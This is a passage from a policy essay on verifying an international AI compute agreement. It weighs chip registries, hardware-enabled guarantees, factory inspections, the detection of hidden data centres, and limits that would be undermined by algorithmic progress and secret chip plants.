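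Volkswagen's diesel cars were certified, and a regulator had legal power over the company. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States, starting with 2009 models, and 11 million worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

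A chip could be designed to cheat in the same way, counting operations correctly only when it detected the laboratory's test program. But the Volkswagen case does little to support factory review. The factories built the cars as designed, with the deceptive software in both the test cars and those on sale, so an inspector who compared finished cars with the approved version would have passed every one. The remedy is a better certification test, with access to the source code and unpredictable trials of products in use. Volkswagen also faced a government that could punish it, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American penalties, but no regulator has that power over a state.

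A French scandal is a closer match for an unwatched factory. Poly Implant Prothèse had European certification for an acceptable breast implant, but it filled many of its implants with cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. The certification company, TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the evidence before the auditors came. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The analogy is still imperfect, because a chemist can identify the wrong silicone in a single implant much more easily than a laboratory can find a few altered circuits in a chip.

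### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 report

If chips could enforce the rules themselves, a treaty might not need registries or inspectors. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expresses hope for this, partly because it might make governments less wary of AI agreements.

The April 2025 report by Aarne and Petrie sets three conditions for doing without a registry:

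- Every device must be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself beyond repair when it detects tampering.
- The mechanism must always be able to block violations, so that nobody needs to find and punish the offender.
- There must be no concern that anyone will break the rules on chips without the mechanism.

All three conditions must hold at once. Aarne and Petrie think they might eventually, but that this would be "very unlikely" when governments first seriously relied on the devices.

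Their caution is justified. The first condition fails because states can probably break the best enclosures now on sale. The second fails for any rule that depends on a user's purpose, which a chip cannot detect. The third fails because the millions of AI chips already in use have no FlexHEG device. Some could receive one later, but officials would need a registry to find them.

The two documents are closer on factories than on registries. In a footnote, the 2024 memo leaves the security of the assembly chain, including the inspection of chip plants, outside its scope. Its claim that inspectors would not be needed therefore applied to finished chips and assumed that someone else would make sure they left the factory in good order. Aarne and Petrie address this with observers and laboratory checks at the plant. The documents' different purposes may partly explain their difference in confidence,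 since the memo was an appeal to funders and research teams, while ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

Better chips could still reduce the number of visits to data centres, but they cannot replace the factory check, because a chip's own report cannot be trusted unless the plant that made it is trustworthy.

### How many proposals would inspect factories

In a July 2026 comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven would have inspectors check what chips are doing. Only three, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, would have inspectors visit chip plants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers have concentrated on keeping known chips under control and paid less attention to new or hidden ones.

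Their count of factory inspections is too low because they leave the entry blank for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. That paper calls for "on-site inspections of suppliers and fabs" and surprise audits of production records. It also proposes that international teams help national regulators compare those records with factory output. Koopmanschap co-wrote the paper, so the blank is probably an oversight.

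The MIRI draft is a borderline case. It requires monitoring of chip plants and cites the missile-factory inspections of 1987 as a precedent, but it does not say that inspectors will enter the plants. If the other entries in the comparison are right, four of the eight proposals include factory inspections, or five counting the MIRI draft.

The correction weakens the claim that most proposals ignore factories, but most still contain little detail about procedure. Wasil and colleagues offer only brief suggestions and acknowledge that a state could conceal a plant. The most detailed plan for a production line, by Aarne and Petrie, is not among the eight. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, the hardest part of factory review between rivals.

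### What a partial regime is worth

An agreement with a missing part can still make cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to leak. Wasil and colleagues argue that imperfect verification methods can cover each other's weaknesses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* overstates how much verification depends on every part when it compares its technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing.

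For example, suppose that hiding 10,000 chips takes 20 accomplices, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting the scheme. The chance that nobody reports it is 36%. If inspectors at the factory make the scheme require 40 accomplices, that chance falls to 13%. The inspectors would help even if they never found a missing chip. In a country like the Soviet Union, however, the chance that any one person speaks out may be far below 5%.

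Even imperfect factory review can be useful. Aarne and Petrie expect it would make the factory a harder target than other parts of the system, so an attacker would turn to smuggling chips or opening them in a data centre, where other checks apply.

Nuclear arms control offers some support for starting with an incomplete system. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections covered only research reactors before expanding to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends building a limited system for AI early, with legal powers that governments can quickly extend when they have the will.

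The strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each type of treaty. A system with only an even chance of catching each violation would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Missed violations might also remain unknown. The record is encouraging but cannot establish a high rate of detection.

Fixing a treaty's inspection rules can also be slow. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement with wider access for inspectors in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each state then had to accept it separately. In six years, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass Belfield's threshold about 19 times.

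A weak agreement can also harm the side that complies with it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the convention. If one country stopped training large models and its rival secretly continued, the country that stopped might be worse off than with no agreement.

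Making cheating more expensive may be enough to reduce smuggling, but raising the cost of a hidden cluster from $250 million to $500 million will not deter a government that badly wants one. Rivals could reduce the danger by first exchanging production figures and admitting factory inspectors, while both are still free to train. They could then set limits on training, but no lower than their count of chips could support.

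## What can escape even when all three parts are in place?

Millions of chips would already exist when a treaty backed by certified chips and factory inspectors took effect. They would lack the required mechanism, and no inspector would have counted them as they left the factory. A violator could also find ways to need fewer chips, or try to make its own in secret.

### The chips already sold

Neither location checks nor power meters can find chips that are in transit or awaiting installation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Assuming it takes three months to put a chip into service, about 16 million of those were running, and the other fifth were in transit or awaiting installation. Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million as a number of chips, but it is probably a measure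 of computing power, because it matches the figure in H100-equivalents.

The stock is now much larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At about that rate, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI traced 78% of the 20.2 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese figure and does not record where chips are. For locations, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten had put the figure at 15%. Such fast progress by one research group suggests that many of the missing sites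 are undocumented rather than hidden.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the US government could count most of the world's stock without a treaty. The Chip Security Act would not provide such a count, because it exempts chips located there.

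Registering a chip is cheap, so Aarne and Petrie would set a fairly low size threshold for compulsory registration. If old chips later proved more dangerous than expected, officials would already know where to find them. But governments could press companies to falsify records, and no census could prove that a secret government data centre does not exist. Aarne and Petrie think the number of unaccounted-for chips could shrink until they mattered no more than consumer chips. That seems optimistic, because a census that found 99% of 50 million H100-equivalents would still miss 500,000. Together, those could perform 10^26 operations, Belfield's reporting threshold, in a little over two days.

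Aarne and Petrie hope that, after the census, manufacturers could recall some old chips and retrofit them with FlexHEG mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. By the FlexHEG researchers' estimate of chip lifetimes, a slow retrofit would reach many chips near the end of their usefulness at the frontier. It would also reach only the chips that owners hand over, so it could make declared chips cheaper to monitor but would not affect hidden ones.

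### Finding a hidden site

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. At that size operators typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey of American commercial buildings in which 43% of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

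Cooling towers are not economical for sites below 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach two proposed training thresholds at half speed.

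| H100-equivalents | Power | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 4 months | 32 years |

A limit of 10^26 operations roughly matches what satellites can detect, since a site small enough to escape detection would need years to perform that many. But sites that satellites would probably miss could easily reach MIRI's limit of 10^24.

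Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of other customers with loads of that size. Inspectors would need utilities to share their records. Surveillance aircraft would need access to the country's airspace, but satellites need no permission.

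The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. But there were only four smaller ones, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be better at detecting data centres than public research suggests.

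Newer chips make detection harder because the visible signs depend on power, not computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 2.4 megawatts in three years, less than that of the largest site the software missed.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A government could put the chips in an existing data centre or factory that already has a large power supply and cooling. Scher and Thiergart also mention naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

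In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world held 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the size of the largest has since doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the largest site at the end of 2026 would be about 16 times that size. A concealed site is therefore unlikely to match the leading developers, but it could match what they had two years earlier.

### Needing fewer chips

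If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today will take 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in a little over four. The training site, which is hard to hide today, would by then look like a supermarket.

A violator who starts from an existing model needs even less computing power. In an April 2026 review of the evidence, Ansari notes that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is at most 10^24, or 12 days on 1,000 H100s. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Some models also improve when they use more computing power on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

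Spreading the work over several sites makes each one harder to find. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level at which satellites are known to detect such sites reliably. Even if the arrangement cost 30% more, a state could afford it. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network.

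Training over the ordinary internet is less advanced. Ansari cites research reporting that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, sites shared updates only once every 38 minutes. Based on its size and its trillion tokens of training data, I estimate that training it took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is a seventeenth of MIRI's limit and less than a thousandth of Belfield's threshold. That research leaves open whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. For now, distributed training is more useful to a government that can lay private cables than to a scattered group of amateurs.

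More sites also mean more people and more construction to hide. If each of 20 sites had a 90% chance of staying secret, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would stay secret would be 12%. Still, Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory, because they cannot count on finding the buildings.

Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics cards from that tracking system, although they acknowledge that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips and are arguably better value. They argue that recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, and that a company or government that bought enough for a frontier cluster would attract attention. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers, and a small tax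 on fast networking features could make new cards less suitable for clusters.

This is persuasive for frontier training but less so for a very low limit. Suppose five gaming cards equal one H100. Someone would need 500,000 cards to match 100,000 H100s, and a purchase that large would be conspicuous. Matching 100 H100s would take only 500 cards. If the cards worked together efficiently, which their slow connections make difficult, they could reach 10^24 operations in about four months. Cryptocurrency miners have pooled such cards for years, and checking private computers for these cards would seriously intrude on privacy.

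### Governing a moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie reply that falling computing requirements matter less than they seem to. A better algorithm also helps the owner of a large cluster, who can use it to train a more capable model. Developers with the most computing power should therefore stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. On this view, an agreement only has to govern the "ever-moving frontier" and need not keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever.

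How well the best models can protect people from weaker ones that escape control depends on the danger. Protection against cyberattacks is plausible, because the best models could find software flaws first and give defenders time to repair them. It is much less plausible against a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A model poses that danger once it reaches a certain level of skill, and it remains dangerous when better models appear. A better model might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. If training the dangerous model took 10^26 operations today, algorithmic progress would cut that to 10^24 in just over four years.

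The reply also fits badly with a treaty meant to stop progress. If the limit on training stays the same, law-abiding developers keep their lead over hidden sites, but better algorithms make their models more capable every year. If the parties keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant, the lead disappears, because hidden sites can keep improving while law-abiding developers cannot. The reply therefore supports agreements that supervise continued development, such as Belfield's, much better than it supports MIRI's proposed halt.

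### Secret chip factories

A secret factory could add to the hidden stock after the census. This is implausible for now because a frontier chip plant is hard to hide and depends on a few suppliers of machines and memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a chip plant to be easier to hide if dangerous training needs so little computing power that simpler chips are enough, because the plant could then be smaller and use older equipment. But they think it would still be easier to find than the data centres that inspectors would already be looking for. Simpler chips would also make the data centre harder to hide, because they use more power. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips five years behind the H100 would need about ten times as much electricity for the same work, so a cluster matching 10,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts.

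Control would also weaken if chipmaking became less concentrated. Ansari estimates that the present concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. More plants would mean more machines to track and more engineers who could run a secret production line. Scher and Thiergart raise the more speculative possibility that highly capable AI could invent ways of making chips that bypass the existing supply chain.

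Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from openly making chips without the agreed protections. Inspectors could report this, but the other parties would have to respond through negotiation or sanctions.

### How fast new chips replace old ones

Chips sold after a new regime begins could soon provide more computing power than all those sold before it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some evidence of a slowdown that is not statistically significant. If that growth continued, the new chips would match the older ones' total computing power in nine months. If sales instead stayed at their 2026 level, this would take about 20 months.

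The table shows how much of the computing power ever sold would predate rules that began at the end of 2026.

| Years after the rules begin | If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | If sales stay at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 36% |

These shares include chips that owners have since retired. Few chips wear out quickly. At the supercomputing centre where technicians replaced 0.45% of the chips a year, less than 2% would fail in four years. Owners will retire most old chips because newer ones are more economical, and many of the retired chips will still work.

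Replacement could therefore make the old stock harder to trace. When a large cloud company sells its used H100s, they may pass from a well-known data centre to hundreds of small buyers. The FlexHEG researchers estimate that chips sold in 2023 will no longer be useful at the frontier by the end of 2027. A rule requiring owners to register each resale or prove that they had destroyed the chip would be most useful before large-scale resale begins.

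If the limit on training is fixed, old chips remain dangerous as their share shrinks. Even 0.1% of 50 million H100-equivalents is 50,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The danger depends on how many chips escaped registration, and therefore on when registration starts. With sales still growing 2.5-fold a year, delaying the start from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 would raise the unregistered stock from 50 million to 125 million H100-equivalents.

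Secure hardware will take longer. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for manufacturers to develop chips with stronger security and for these to make up most of the stock. Under Ansari's longer estimate, this could finish in 2034 or later, after his pessimistic date for when chipmaking becomes less concentrated. Recording serial numbers and buyers when chips are sold requires no new hardware, and Ansari recommends that governments start coordinating their registry standards now.
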